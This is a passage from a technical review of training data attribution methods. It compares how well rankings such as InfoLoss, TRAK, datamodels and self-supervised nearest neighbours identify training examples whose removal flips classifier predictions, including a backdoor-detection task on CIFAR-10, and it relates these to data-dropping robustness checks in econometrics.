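$$\text{InfoLoss}(S; x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{variance at } x \text{ without } S}{\text{variance at } x \text{ with all the data}}.$$

If deleting a set raises the variance at the query from 0.10 to 0.15, its information loss is ½ log 1.5, or about 0.2.

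A trained network gives one fixed output, so the method gets a variance from a Bayesian linear regression instead. The regression represents each example by a compressed gradient of the network's output. A standard formula gives the variance, which depends on the inputs and an assumed noise level but not on the training labels.

Finding the best set directly would again mean trying every combination, so the method builds the set greedily. It picks the example whose removal raises the variance most, recalculates, and repeats until it has *k* examples. Because of the recalculation, a near-copy of an example already in the set counts for less.

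Tailor and colleagues also test two variants that need less computation. InfoGain starts from no data and measures how much a set would reduce the variance if the model trained on that set alone. Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value for this criterion, though the guarantee applies only to variance and not to flips. The second variant simplifies each step of InfoGain so that a vector database can carry it out as a search.

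The baselines were EK-FAC influence, TRAK, the gradient dot product, representation similarity and random choice. The order differed from one dataset to the next:

- **Fashion-MNIST, small network.** All three new methods flipped more predictions than any baseline at every budget, and the gap widened as the budget grew. The simplified InfoGain was usually first, and EK-FAC influence was the best baseline.
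- **CIFAR-10, ResNet-9.** The new methods led again, with InfoGain strongest at small and middling budgets and InfoLoss at the largest. TRAK was so close behind that the curves mostly overlap.
- **RTE, BERT.** EK-FAC influence tended to lead at the smaller budgets. InfoLoss and InfoGain caught up at the larger ones, while the simplified InfoGain lagged behind the exact version but beat the remaining baselines.

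The best baseline was EK-FAC influence on two datasets and TRAK on the third, so testing only one dataset would have given a misleading order. The RTE result rests on only 50 queries. If half of them flip, the standard error from the choice of queries alone is about seven percentage points, compared with five for 100 queries. The differences between methods are somewhat more certain than that because the methods share the same queries, but small gaps between the RTE curves are weak evidence.

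Two features of the setup favour the new methods. Tailor and colleagues tuned the assumed noise level on a smaller removal test with 25 separate queries, choosing the value that changed the margin most, but they set the damping for EK-FAC influence by a published rule of thumb. They also acknowledge that the same-class restriction may have amplified their methods' success. A score that ignores labels does not distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones, and the restriction removes many of the harmful ones from the pool.

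TRAK used one network instead of the usual average over several. On Fashion-MNIST, Bae and colleagues report that TRAK's linear datamodeling score rose from 0.08 with one network to 0.26 with ten, while TracIn's rose only from 0.20 to 0.21. This makes TRAK's near-tie on CIFAR-10 more impressive, and its weaker result on Fashion-MNIST counts less against it.

### A planted cause that the removal test would not reveal

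The CIFAR-10 ranking looks very different in the backdoor task with the planted patch, where the right answer is known. Tailor and colleagues recorded the share of planted images in each method's top 50 and the reciprocal rank of the first planted image, which is 1 if that image is ranked first, ½ if it is second, and so on.

| Method | Planted images found in top 50 | Mean reciprocal rank | Place in the CIFAR-10 removal test |
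| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InfoLoss | 100% | 0.999 | leading group |
| InfoGain | 97.4% | 0.998 | leading group |
| Representation similarity | 98.5% | 1.000 | below TRAK |
| EK-FAC influence | 5.8% | 0.504 | below TRAK |
| Gradient dot product | 1.0% | 0.217 | below TRAK |
| TRAK | 0.9% | 0.189 | close behind the leaders |
| Random choice | 1.1% | 0.045 | below TRAK |

TRAK did no better than chance on the first measure and slightly better on the second, since the first planted image tended to appear higher in its list than in a random one. EK-FAC influence often ranked a planted image at or near the top, but it found only about three of the 50. Someone looking at its first few images might well notice the patch, but deleting its top 50 would leave most of the planted images in place.

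These methods probably missed the planted images because they give less weight to examples that the network has learned well. TRAK multiplies each training example's score by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the example's own label. The loss gradients in EK-FAC influence and the gradient dot product shrink similarly. The patch is easy to learn, so *p* is likely to be close to 1 for the planted images. At *p* = 0.999 the factor is 0.001, while an ordinary image with *p* = 0.8 has a factor of 0.2, which is 200 times as large. Representation similarity and the information-based methods, which did find the planted images, have no such factor.

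The contrast shows that a method with a good removal curve can still fail to find the cause of a prediction. It does not show that TRAK's removal result was a fluke, because the two tasks use different queries. The removal test uses ordinary photographs that the network classifies correctly, and their support may be spread over hundreds of training images. The backdoor task uses images with the patch, which the network misclassifies because of 50 training images that share one artificial feature. TRAK may rank the relevant training images well for the first kind of query and badly for the second.

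The backdoor task also involved no retraining. Each class had its own patch, so deleting all 50 planted images would leave the network with no example of that patch to learn from. Deleting TRAK's top 50 would presumably leave the backdoor working, but nobody has checked. A removal test on the patched queries would show whether it does. In that test, a flip would mean that the prediction returned to the correct class.

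Representation similarity, by contrast, found nearly all the planted images but trailed TRAK on ordinary queries. Images that share a conspicuous patch probably lie close together in the network's feature space, which makes them easy for a similarity ranking to find. An ordinary photograph of a frog has no such patch, and the training images closest to it need not be the ones that most affect how the network classifies it.

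### Removals and flips by method

The table lists these results alongside the numerical results from the search for the smallest set. Ranges in the third column run from the smallest to the largest preset budget.

| Study and dataset | Method | Examples removed per query | Predictions flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Datamodels, 300,000 networks | fewer than 40 | 20% |
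| | | 250 or fewer | about 50% |
| | Best of the other rankings | over 600 | 20% |
| Singla and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Datamodels, 10,000 networks | up to 500 | 23% |
| | | up to 1,280 | 31% |
| | TRAK, 20 networks | up to 500 | 16% |
| | | up to 1,280 | 28% |
| Bae and colleagues, four datasets | SOURCE | six budgets | more than EK-FAC influence, TRAK, TracIn and representation similarity |
| Choe and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | LoGra | preset budgets | slightly fewer than EK-FAC influence, more than the other baselines |
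| *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Four methods, trained and untrained networks | preset budgets | more than random removal |
| Tailor and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | InfoLoss, InfoGain | 50–300 | more than any baseline, EK-FAC influence next |
| Tailor and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | InfoLoss, InfoGain | 200–1,200 | slightly more than TRAK |
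| Tailor and colleagues, RTE | InfoLoss, InfoGain | 20–120 | fewer than EK-FAC influence at first, similar later |

Comparisons are safest between methods that one group tested on the same dataset, because the queries and training procedure were the same. The figures from Ilyas and colleagues are a partial exception, because the group tested the other rankings on only 100 of its 300 images.

Rows from different groups can describe different experiments even when the dataset name is the same. Bae and colleagues trained on about 6,000 Fashion-MNIST images and Tailor and colleagues on 15,000, so 300 deletions remove about 5% of the data in one case and 2% in the other. When retraining, Bae and colleagues varied the random seed, while Tailor and colleagues kept the same initial weights and order of examples.

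The SOURCE and LoGra results are the most comparable across papers. Choe and colleagues copied the networks and training settings of Bae and colleagues, and both groups tested EK-FAC influence. SOURCE beat EK-FAC influence and LoGra fell slightly short of it, which suggests that SOURCE would beat LoGra. But Choe and colleagues used much heavier damping for EK-FAC influence, a tenth of the average curvature, so the two groups' baselines were not quite the same.

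On CIFAR-10, TRAK with 20 networks did far worse than full datamodels in the test by Singla and colleagues. With a single network, it came close to the top in the test by Tailor and colleagues, but that test did not include datamodels, so the two results are compatible. None of the groups in the table ran SOURCE, InfoLoss and full datamodels on the same queries, so it is unknown which would flip the most predictions at a given budget.

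## Comparison with random removal and nearest-neighbour removal

Deleting a few hundred training images and retraining can flip some predictions, no matter which images are deleted. We need to know how many predictions would have flipped anyway before crediting an attribution method with its flips. Experimenters use three controls: random removal from the whole training set, random removal from the query's class, and removal of the training examples most similar to the query.

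### What each control isolates

Random removal from the whole set measures the effect of having less data, which is small on CIFAR-10. The networks of Ilyas and colleagues classified 93.0% of test images correctly when trained on all 50,000 images, and 89.6% when trained on a random half. Deleting 1,280 random images removes only 2.6% of the data, so it should flip very few predictions. Most of the predictions that do flip probably had margins close to zero, and a new random seed might have flipped them without any deletions.

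Random removal within the query's class also shrinks that class relative to the others. If all 1,280 removed images are frogs, the network trains on 3,720 frogs instead of 5,000, while every other class keeps all its images. This makes the network less likely to predict "frog". An attribution method whose top-ranked images nearly all share the query's label benefits from this effect however well it orders them, so random removal within the class is the fairer control for it.

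Nearest-neighbour removal deletes the training images closest to the query in some feature space. It tests whether attribution adds anything to plain similarity. In an invented example with a fixed removal budget, random removal flips 2 of 100 queries, random removal within the class flips 6, nearest-neighbour removal flips 25 and an attribution method flips 40. A paper that compared the method only with random removal would report 38 extra flips, but the method flips only 15 more queries than nearest-neighbour removal.

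The nearest-neighbour control is harder to specify than the other two, because the experimenter has to choose a network to supply the features and a distance measure. With poor features, almost any attribution method will outperform it.

### Features from the classifier itself

The obvious feature space for nearest-neighbour removal is the last hidden layer of the classifier under study. Ilyas and colleagues tried this in 2022 and found it weak, as it was one of the rankings that needed over 600 deletions to flip a fifth of the queries. Changing the distance measure didn't help, since Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance (which allows for correlations between features) lowered the margin by similar amounts, and the plain dot product did worse. Park and colleagues also found, using the linear datamodeling score, that representation similarity predicted the behaviour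 of retrained networks poorly.

One possible reason is that training a classifier on labels does little to preserve differences within a class. Its last layer has to separate frogs from cats, but it can place two very different frogs close together. A frog's nearest neighbours in that layer may then be little more than a sample of typical frogs.

### A ranking from one self-supervised network

In 2023, Singla and colleagues challenged the early finding by changing the features. They trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images with MoCo (momentum contrast), a self-supervised method that uses no labels. The network learns to give similar features to two randomly altered copies of an image and different features to other images. Its features must therefore capture what distinguishes one frog from another.

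To rank the training images for a query, they proceeded as follows.

1. Compute the MoCo features of the query and of every training image with the same label.
2. Train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, with the query as the only positive example and all of those training images as negatives.
3. Rank the training images by their position relative to the resulting boundary, starting with those most like the query.

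This distance, called an exemplar SVM, gives most weight to the features that set the query apart from the rest of its class, whereas Euclidean distance counts every feature equally. If the query is a frog on a red leaf, the exemplar SVM should favour other frogs on red backgrounds. It found smaller sets than Euclidean distance did with every kind of feature for which Singla and colleagues compared the two.

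The procedure doesn't use the classifier's gradients, outputs or training settings. The test then measured how many images had to be removed from the top of this ranking before a ResNet-9 classifier got the query wrong. For each of the 100 CIFAR-10 queries described earlier, the bisection search trained five networks at each of seven budgets, or 3,500 networks per attribution method. A query counted as flipped when most of the five networks misclassified it, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had used the average margin.

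With up to 1,280 deletions, the single MoCo network flipped 55% of the queries, compared with 31% for datamodels built from 10,000 networks and 28% for TRAK with 20 networks. With fewer than 500 deletions, MoCo and those datamodels each flipped 23%, and TRAK flipped 16%. Most of MoCo's lead came from deletions that removed between a tenth and a quarter of the query's class. Singla and colleagues did not test random removal within the class, which would have shown how many of the additional flips would follow from removing any set of that size from the class.

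Datamodels from 300,000 networks still did better on removal, although the MoCo ranking matched their estimate for 14 of the 100 queries. Compared with datamodels from 50,000 networks, the MoCo ranking gave a smaller set for 16 queries, an equally large one for 44, and did worse for the other 40. Many of the ties are presumably queries that neither method could flip within the limit.

The MoCo ranking took much less compute than either because it required training only one network. That network trained for 800 passes through the data, about 33 times as many as a single ResNet-9 classifier.

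Singla and colleagues also varied the source of the features:

- A ResNet-9 trained with MoCo gave better rankings than a ResNet-9 trained on labels, so the advantage does not depend on having a larger network.
- BYOL and SimCLR, two other self-supervised methods, also beat training on labels. A third, DINO, did not when trained on CIFAR-10.
- Features from MoCo v3 and DINO networks trained on ImageNet did very well, even though those networks had learned from a different dataset and had a different architecture from the classifier.
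- DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to human judgements of which images look alike, did not improve on MoCo.

The ImageNet result is the most surprising, because the network could pick out images whose removal flipped the classifier's predictions even though it had been trained on neither the classifier's data nor its task. The DreamSim result suggests that a ranking that matches human judgement more closely isn't necessarily better at finding such images.

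### Small budgets, wrong labels and ImageNet

Gradient cosine similarity ranks training images by the angle between their loss gradient and the query's. Singla and colleagues computed it with a ResNet-9 trained on labels and found that it beat the MoCo ranking below 200 removals but fell behind at larger budgets. Small budgets matter most to someone who wants to inspect the examples behind a prediction, since nobody will look through a thousand images. At a large budget, a method can succeed by removing the query's whole neighbourhood, even if it ranks the images within that neighbourhood in the wrong order.

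The MoCo ranking performed best when used to choose images to mislabel. Fewer than 30 wrong labels flipped 47% of the queries, compared with 50% for datamodels from 300,000 networks and 20% for TRAK with 100 networks. For 32% of the queries, the MoCo ranking gave a smaller set to mislabel than the full datamodels did. Similarity has an advantage here because a wrong label on a near-copy of the query trains the network to misclassify that kind of image.

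On ImageNet, Singla and colleagues used a publicly available MoCo network and 30 queries, and deleted up to 1,000 images for each query. Deleting the top-ranked images flipped four queries with fewer than 16 deletions and 16 queries with fewer than 130, which is about a tenth of the roughly 1,300 training images in an ImageNet class. TRAK gave much looser bounds with either one or four networks.

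The ImageNet bounds are less certain than the CIFAR-10 ones because only one network was trained at each budget. The classifiers had an accuracy of 67%, so some queries will have been misclassified by chance. The search records the smallest budget at which a query is misclassified, so these chance mistakes make the bounds look tighter than they are. They affect TRAK's bounds too, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between the methods.

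### Scores from one architecture, removals on another

A score that describes how a particular network uses its data should be less useful when a different kind of network is retrained. When Singla and colleagues applied ResNet-9 scores to MobileNetV2, as described earlier, TRAK with 100 networks and datamodels from 50,000 became much less effective. The MoCo ranking still gave accurate estimates and overtook both. Its list of images is the same for every classifier, so it contains nothing specific to ResNet-9 that could make its estimates for MobileNetV2 less accurate.

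Only the datamodels from 300,000 networks still produced smaller sets than the MoCo ranking. This suggests that their scores contain a good deal of information about which training images affect a classification in both architectures, and that MoCo similarity does not capture this information.

Other work has measured transfer in different ways. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* computed TRAK scores on a stand-in model and used the linear datamodeling score to measure how well they described the target model, for images, music and text. The scores were useful when the two models had similar architectures, but differences in architecture could make them substantially worse, even between models with about the same number of parameters. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that training data influences models consistently across scale. These results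 suggest that changing the architecture harms the scores more than changing the size does.

### Knowledge of the data or knowledge of the model

The MoCo ranking does not use the classifier, so it would give the same list for two classifiers trained on the same photographs, even if they relied on different frogs to recognise the query. The list would then be wrong for at least one of them. Yet removing its top-ranked examples flipped almost twice as many predictions as removing those chosen by TRAK with 20 networks, which uses the classifier's gradients. Success on the removal test may therefore depend more on information about the data than on information about the model.

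The linear datamodeling score supports this reading. To compute it, Singla and colleagues had to turn their ranking into signed scores, so they took the inverse of the distance, made it positive for images with the query's label and negative for the rest, and set everything outside the top 5% to zero. This scored 0.08, the same as TRAK with five networks, while datamodels computed from 10,000 networks scored 0.24. Those datamodels were much better at predicting what networks would do after training on random subsets, but deleting 1,280 images flipped far fewer queries when the datamodels chose the images than when Singla and colleagues' ranking did.

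Singla and colleagues instead conclude from this contrast that the removal test is the better guide to a method's usefulness for debugging, because it measures the effect of changes aimed at one particular prediction. This is reasonable if the aim is to find a set of images whose removal flips a prediction, since the MoCo ranking often yields one, as retraining confirms. But the same result gives little support to the claim that the ranking explains how this particular classifier, rather than some other one, arrived at its answer.

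The full datamodels flipped more predictions than the MoCo ranking, and gradient cosine similarity did better than MoCo at small budgets. Both methods use information from trained classifiers. Singla and colleagues note that the training images datamodels rank highest vary more in appearance than the MoCo neighbours, which they think suggests that something besides visual similarity contributes. Clearly beating a strong nearest-neighbour ranking is therefore much better evidence that a method captures something about the model than beating only random removal.

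### The CLIP experiment

Nearest neighbours did much worse in an experiment by Park and colleagues on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of a matching pair similar. The query is an image and its caption, and the output studied is the cosine similarity between their embeddings.

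The group trained CLIP models on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and picked 100 image-caption pairs from its validation set. For each pair, they deleted the top-ranked training pairs, retrained ten times from scratch and measured the average fall in similarity between its image and caption. Deleting the 400 pairs that TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity by 0.36. Deleting the 400 nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11, and deleting the pairs chosen by TracIn had no significant effect. To find the nearest neighbours, the group used CLIP embeddings and averaged the image and caption similarities.

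TRAK's top-ranked examples also looked different from the nearest neighbours. For one query, the nearest neighbour was a picture of a polar bear. TRAK gave it a negative score, meaning that it made the match harder to learn. For another query, whose caption did not mention giraffes, the nearest neighbours all showed giraffes. TRAK's top-ranked examples had captions with the phrase "a couple of animals", and some showed no giraffe.

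This result and the CIFAR-10 result can both hold, because the experiments differ in several ways.

One difference is that Park and colleagues took their features from the model under study, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done with classifiers. Singla and colleagues also got poor results from a classifier's own features, and better ones after switching to MoCo features and an exemplar SVM. Neither Park's group nor Singla's tried self-supervised features on the CLIP task, so the experiment compares TRAK with a similarity baseline that may be weak.

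The task also matters, and may matter more. In a classifier, training images of frogs all push the network towards the answer "frog", so deleting the ones nearest to a frog query usually removes support for that answer. CLIP has no such shared label. It learns to match each image with its own caption and reject the other captions in the batch. A training pair that closely resembles the query can therefore weaken the query's match, by teaching the model to keep similar images and captions apart. Deleting such a pair makes the match easier, which cancels some of the effect of deleting helpful pairs. This would explain the polar bear's negative score, since similarity alone doesn't distinguish harmful pairs from helpful ones.

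The experiments also differ in budget and measurement. The CLIP result is for 400 deletions, and on CIFAR-10 the MoCo ranking led TRAK only modestly at 500. The CLIP experiment averages the fall in a continuous quantity, while the CIFAR-10 test counts how many queries cross a threshold. A method that lowers many margins slightly can flip many queries if their margins were already small, without a large average effect.

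Results on text conflict in a similar way. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

### Stronger features in tests of image generators

The 2025 and 2026 comparisons with stronger features mostly concern image generators. These models turn random noise into a picture step by step. After deleting training images and retraining, the experimenter can start from the same noise and see how much the picture has changed.

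In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) tested a generator trained on about 100,000 MS COCO images, using 110 generated pictures as queries. They removed 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images for each query. Similarity search with unmodified DINO features was fast but less accurate than slower methods that make the model unlearn the generated picture and check which training images it also forgets. Training a small network on top of existing features to imitate the ranking from one of these slower methods produced a better similarity search.

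In their comparison of features before this extra training, caption similarity predicted the slower method's ranking better than image similarity did, which fits the CLIP experiment. After the training, image features predicted the ranking better than caption features, and a combination of both worked best. For a model that learns from images and text together, a nearest-neighbour control that uses only the images may be too weak.

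In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) built random removal into their measure. For each of 20 generated pictures, they deleted the top-ranked 2% of training images, retrained, and compared the changes in the picture with the changes after random deletions. A score of 0.5 means that a method's deletions changed the pictures no more than random ones did, and 1 means that the two sets of changes did not overlap. Random removal is a clean control here because the regenerated pictures stayed very similar even after random removal of 40% of the data.

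*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* repeated the comparison with the same kind of test. The table gives both papers' scores, averaged over four measures of how much a picture changed, with Serrà and colleagues' scores first. ArtBench-10 is a collection of paintings and other artworks. D-TRAK and DAS are gradient methods that adapt TRAK's approach to image generators, MUCS is Serrà and colleagues' unlearning method, and TID is a gradient method that the second paper introduces.

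| Ranking | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP neighbours | 0.660 / 0.613 | 0.654 / 0.590 | 0.716 / 0.704 |
| DINO neighbours | 0.630 / 0.631 | 0.576 / 0.567 | 0.720 / 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 / 0.671 | 0.748 / 0.720 | 0.713 / 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.786 / 0.762 | 0.762 / 0.804 | 0.715 / 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.897 / 0.870 | 0.843 / 0.850 | 0.757 / 0.738 |
| TID | – / 0.835 | – / 0.889 | – / 0.783 |

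On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, nearest neighbours did better than random removal but worse than all the attribution methods in the table. On MS COCO, DINO neighbours were level with DAS in both papers and within 0.01 of MUCS in the second. In the first paper, the gap narrowed between CIFAR-10 and MS COCO because DINO neighbours gained 0.09 while DAS fell by 0.07 and MUCS by 0.14. The papers share several authors and a test design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

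The highest-scoring method on MS COCO also depended on how the experimenters measured the change in a picture. DINO neighbours scored highest in both papers under CLIP similarity, which responds more to what a picture shows than to its exact pixels. Removing pictures of similar things may change what the generated picture shows but affect its layout and texture less than removing the pictures chosen by MUCS or TID.

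Serrà and colleagues also added the similarity rankings to MUCS, and the effect varied by dataset. On MS COCO, the score rose from 0.757 to 0.801, so similarity supplied something that MUCS had missed. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.897 to 0.713.

Two further papers attribute pictures to whole groups of training images. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) retrained generators with one cluster of images missing at a time. Similarity in the feature space of DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, predicted the effect better than CLIP similarity, which in turn predicted it better than gradient similarity. The order was the same when the clusters were defined with CLIP features instead of DINOv2 features, so DINOv2's advantage did not arise simply because its features had been used to define the clusters. The weaker methods usually missed the most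 influential of the 12 clusters. Gradient similarity identified it 13.3% of the time and the better CLIP version 17.8%, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. *GUDA* (2026) found CLIP similarity competitive at ranking groups but usually weaker at identifying the most influential one.

For classifiers, the challenge from 2023 remains largely unanswered. In 2026, Tailor and colleagues adopted the same-class restriction used by Singla and colleagues, but their nearest-neighbour baseline used features from the classifier's own last hidden layer, a kind of feature that had already proved weak. Their methods beat that baseline, but it is still unknown whether they would also beat a MoCo ranking with an exemplar SVM.

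## Redundant examples and the limits of scoring one example at a time

Rank-and-pick scores each training example separately and deletes the *k* highest-scoring ones. This finds the most damaging set if the effect of deleting a set equals the sum of the effects of deleting each member alone. Often it doesn't, because training examples contain overlapping information.

Suppose five training images support the query, a photograph of a frog. A and B are copies of the same picture, while C, D and E show three other frogs. The margin is 1.2 if at least one of A and B is present, plus 0.3 for each of C, D and E, minus 1.0:

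$$\text{margin} = 1.2\cdot\mathbf{1}[A \text{ or } B] + 0.3\,\big(\mathbf{1}[C]+\mathbf{1}[D]+\mathbf{1}[E]\big) - 1.0 .$$

With all five images the margin is 1.2 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 1.1. Deleting A alone changes nothing because B is still there, and vice versa, so A and B both have leave-one-out scores of 0, while C, D and E each score 0.3. Deleting images from highest score to lowest therefore removes C, D and E first, and the prediction flips only once all five are gone. Deleting just A and B would also flip it, because the margin falls to −0.1.

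The scores change if we average each image's effect over random halves of the training set, as datamodels effectively do. A matters only when B is absent, which happens about half the time, so its average effect is 0.6. B's average is also 0.6, for the same reason. C, D and E stay at 0.3, so the two copies now rank highest.

| Images deleted | Leave-one-out order | Margin | Random-halves order | Margin |
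| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1.1 | – | 1.1 |
| 1 | C | 0.8 | A | 1.1 |
| 2 | C, D | 0.5 | A, B | −0.1 |
| 3 | C, D, E | 0.2 | | |
| 4 | C, D, E, A | 0.2 | | |
| 5 | C, D, E, A, B | −1.0 | | |

Training on random halves of the data works well for scoring pairs of copies but less well for larger groups. With three copies, each one matters only when the other two are absent, so its score is 1.2 × ¼ = 0.3, the same as the other frogs. With four copies, the score is 0.15, and the copies drop to the bottom of the list. Smaller subsets would help, since a random tenth of the data rarely contains a second copy, but networks trained on so little data are less reliable for predicting how a network trained on all of it behaves.

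Real networks don't switch as sharply as this, and deleting one of two near-copies usually shifts the margin a little. Simple models are the easiest place to study how much redundancy matters in practice, because retraining them takes little compute.

### Evidence from text classifiers

Yang and colleagues ran both searches, the single influence ranking and the repeated search for a smaller set, on five binary text classification datasets. The table gives percentages of all test examples. "Set found" means the predicted change was large enough to flip the prediction, and "flipped" means the prediction did change after retraining.

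| Dataset (training examples) | Features | Set found | Flipped, one ranking | Flipped, repeated search | Average size, one ranking | Average size, repeated search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movie reviews (6,920) | Word counts | 78% | 78% | 78% | 247 | 151 |
| | BERT | 79% | 76% | 72% | 484 | 303 |
| Essay grades (11,678) | Word counts | 12% | 12% | 11% | 352 | 134 |
| | BERT | 9% | 9% | 8% | 484 | 135 |
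| Emotions (9,025) | Word counts | 91% | 91% | 91% | 500 | 345 |
| | BERT | 83% | 78% | 71% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech (9,632) | Word counts | 67% | 65% | 60% | 808 | 415 |
| | BERT | 53% | 49% | 44% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweet sentiment (18,000) | Word counts | 99% | 98% | 91% | 345 | 177 |
| | BERT | 90% | 73% | 68% | 858 | 569 |

The repeated search always gave smaller sets, but it never flipped more predictions, and in eight of the ten rows it flipped fewer. This is probably because summed influence scores tend to underestimate the effect of deleting a group of similar examples. A set chosen from a single ranking is then larger than it needs to be, which leaves a margin for error that the repeated search removes. Part of the reduction in size therefore comes from sets that are too small to flip the prediction.

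For about nine essays in ten, neither search found a set of training examples whose removal would flip the prediction, even after adding up the influence of every example that supported it. Such a set must exist, because the task was to pick out the top 10% of essays, and a classifier trained without any essays from the other 90% would have no reason to put an essay in the lower group. The failure therefore reflects the limits of adding up influence scores, and those predictions may be much less robust than the failed searches suggest.

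Set size was correlated with the model's confidence, but many predictions made with moderate or high confidence depended on few examples. In one case the model classed a favourable review as negative. The review praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". According to the search, deleting a single negative training review, which complained of a mixture of "sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have reversed the prediction. The two reviews have little in common beyond a few words, and someone could use that as evidence to contest the result.

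A follow-up by Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for examples to relabel instead of delete. On loan applications, movie reviews and hate speech, the repeated search for deletions returned sets 4.6 to 8.3 times as large as the relabelling sets. Redundancy probably accounts for some of this gap, because a duplicate can take the place of a deleted example but contradicts a relabelled one. The abstract's claim that relabelling under 2% of the training data can always flip a prediction is too strong, since 39% to 87% of test predictions flipped after retraining, depending on the dataset and features.

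### Dropping data in econometrics

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a study's conclusion depends on a handful of observations. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) proposed a quick check that gives every data point a weight of 1, calculates how fast the result changes as each weight falls, and picks the points with the largest effects. This is an influence function followed by rank-and-pick. Rerunning the analysis without those points shows whether the conclusion actually changes. If it does, the number of points dropped is an upper bound on the smallest number whose removal would change it, as in the CIFAR-10 search.

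In a trial of microcredit in Mexico, one observation out of about 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on household profit was positive or negative. Dropping less than 1% of the sample reversed some of the health results in a study of Medicaid in Oregon. Other results held even when 5% or 10% of the sample was removed.

Broderick and colleagues trace such fragility to a signal that is weak relative to the noise in the data, which can happen without outliers or a badly specified model. Collecting more data doesn't fix it, so a conclusion can be fragile even when its standard error is tiny. For example, the average of a million numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of 0.001, so it is about 20 standard errors above zero. But dropping the largest 1% of the numbers lowers the average by about 0.027, which makes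 it negative.

The check can also miss fragility. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested it and several alternatives on ordinary least squares, the standard form of linear regression. In one dataset, 1,000 points followed a line with a slope of about −1, and one extra point lay a million units away along both axes. That point pulled the fitted slope to nearly +1, but the influence ranking still put one of the 1,000 ordinary points first for removal. A point's influence score is proportional to its residual, its distance from the fitted line, and an extreme outlier pulls the line so close that its residual is almost zero.

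Calculating the exact effect of dropping each point solves this case, but it failed when Huang and colleagues placed ten points far to the right of 1,000 others. The slope was 0.52 with the ten points and −0.99 without them. Adding up exact individual effects selected some of the ten along with some ordinary points, and dropping that mixture did not change the slope's sign. Statisticians call this masking, because one outlier hides the effect of another. Huang and colleagues prove that masking can be severe with only two outliers, which behave much like frogs A and B. As the two move away from the rest of the data together, the sum of their individual effects tends to zero, but the effect of dropping both does not. If the rest of the data has a slope of −1, dropping the pair changes the slope by 2.

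A greedy search got both datasets right. It drops the point with the largest exact effect, refits the regression, re-scores the remaining points and repeats. It was the only method Huang and colleagues compared that passed every test, on both real and synthetic data. They could make it fail only with deliberately constructed datasets.

### How far off are the upper bounds?

Showing that removing any smaller set of examples would not change the result requires a lower bound, which is much harder to get than an upper bound. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, used exact optimisation to find small sets or rule them out. The method worked well for regressions with very few variables, but ruling sets out was a serious computational problem even with three variables.

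*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) made much more progress. Its algorithms compute a lower bound on the number of deletions needed to reverse the sign of a coefficient. The bound holds for any dataset, and the algorithms can handle tens of thousands of observations with hundreds of variables. In a study of whether democracies report economic growth more accurately than dictatorships, the best earlier search reversed the conclusion by deleting 110 of 3,895 observations. The new algorithms show that at least 29 deletions are necessary, so the true minimum lies between 29 and 110. For one regression on a cash-transfer programme, both numbers were 5, so the minimum is exactly 5.

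Across all 14 regressions that Rubinstein and Hopkins examined, the best set found was between 1 and 3.8 times as large as the certified minimum. The greedy searches in these studies were therefore off by at most a factor of about four, and perhaps by much less, but they could do worse on other data. Rubinstein and Hopkins also built a dataset whose conclusion survives the deletion of any 158 observations, then altered one variable slightly. The altered version was extremely fragile, but neither the influence ranking nor the greedy search detected this.

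The same algorithms can in principle bound the data support of a single prediction if the quantity of interest is the regression's output for the query. But they apply only to linear regression, which Rubinstein and Hopkins regard as a step towards neural networks. The CIFAR-10 search gives upper bounds but no lower bound.

### When re-scoring helps

Hu and colleagues analysed both the greedy search and sums of individual effects for linear regression to explain why the search succeeded where the sums failed. They found two ways in which a group's effect differs from the sum of its members' individual effects.

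They call one of these amplification. If the training set contains *c* copies of an example, each with leverage *h*, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of deleting one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch},$$

which is always larger than *c*. For two copies with a leverage of 0.1, the ratio is 2.25, so adding up the individual effects is only slightly wrong. With a leverage of 0.4 it is 6, and as the leverage approaches 0.5 it grows without limit. Copies of an unusual example can therefore look harmless one at a time and still form the most damaging set.

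Cancellation is the opposite case. Suppose deleting P changes the prediction by 1.0 and deleting Q changes it by 0.6, but deleting both changes it by only 0.7. Rank-and-pick deletes both, which changes the prediction less than deleting P alone. A greedy search deletes P, re-scores Q, finds that its effect is now −0.3, and keeps Q in the training set. Hu and colleagues prove that re-scoring finds the best set of up to two examples in this situation, provided that the set includes the example with the largest individual effect.

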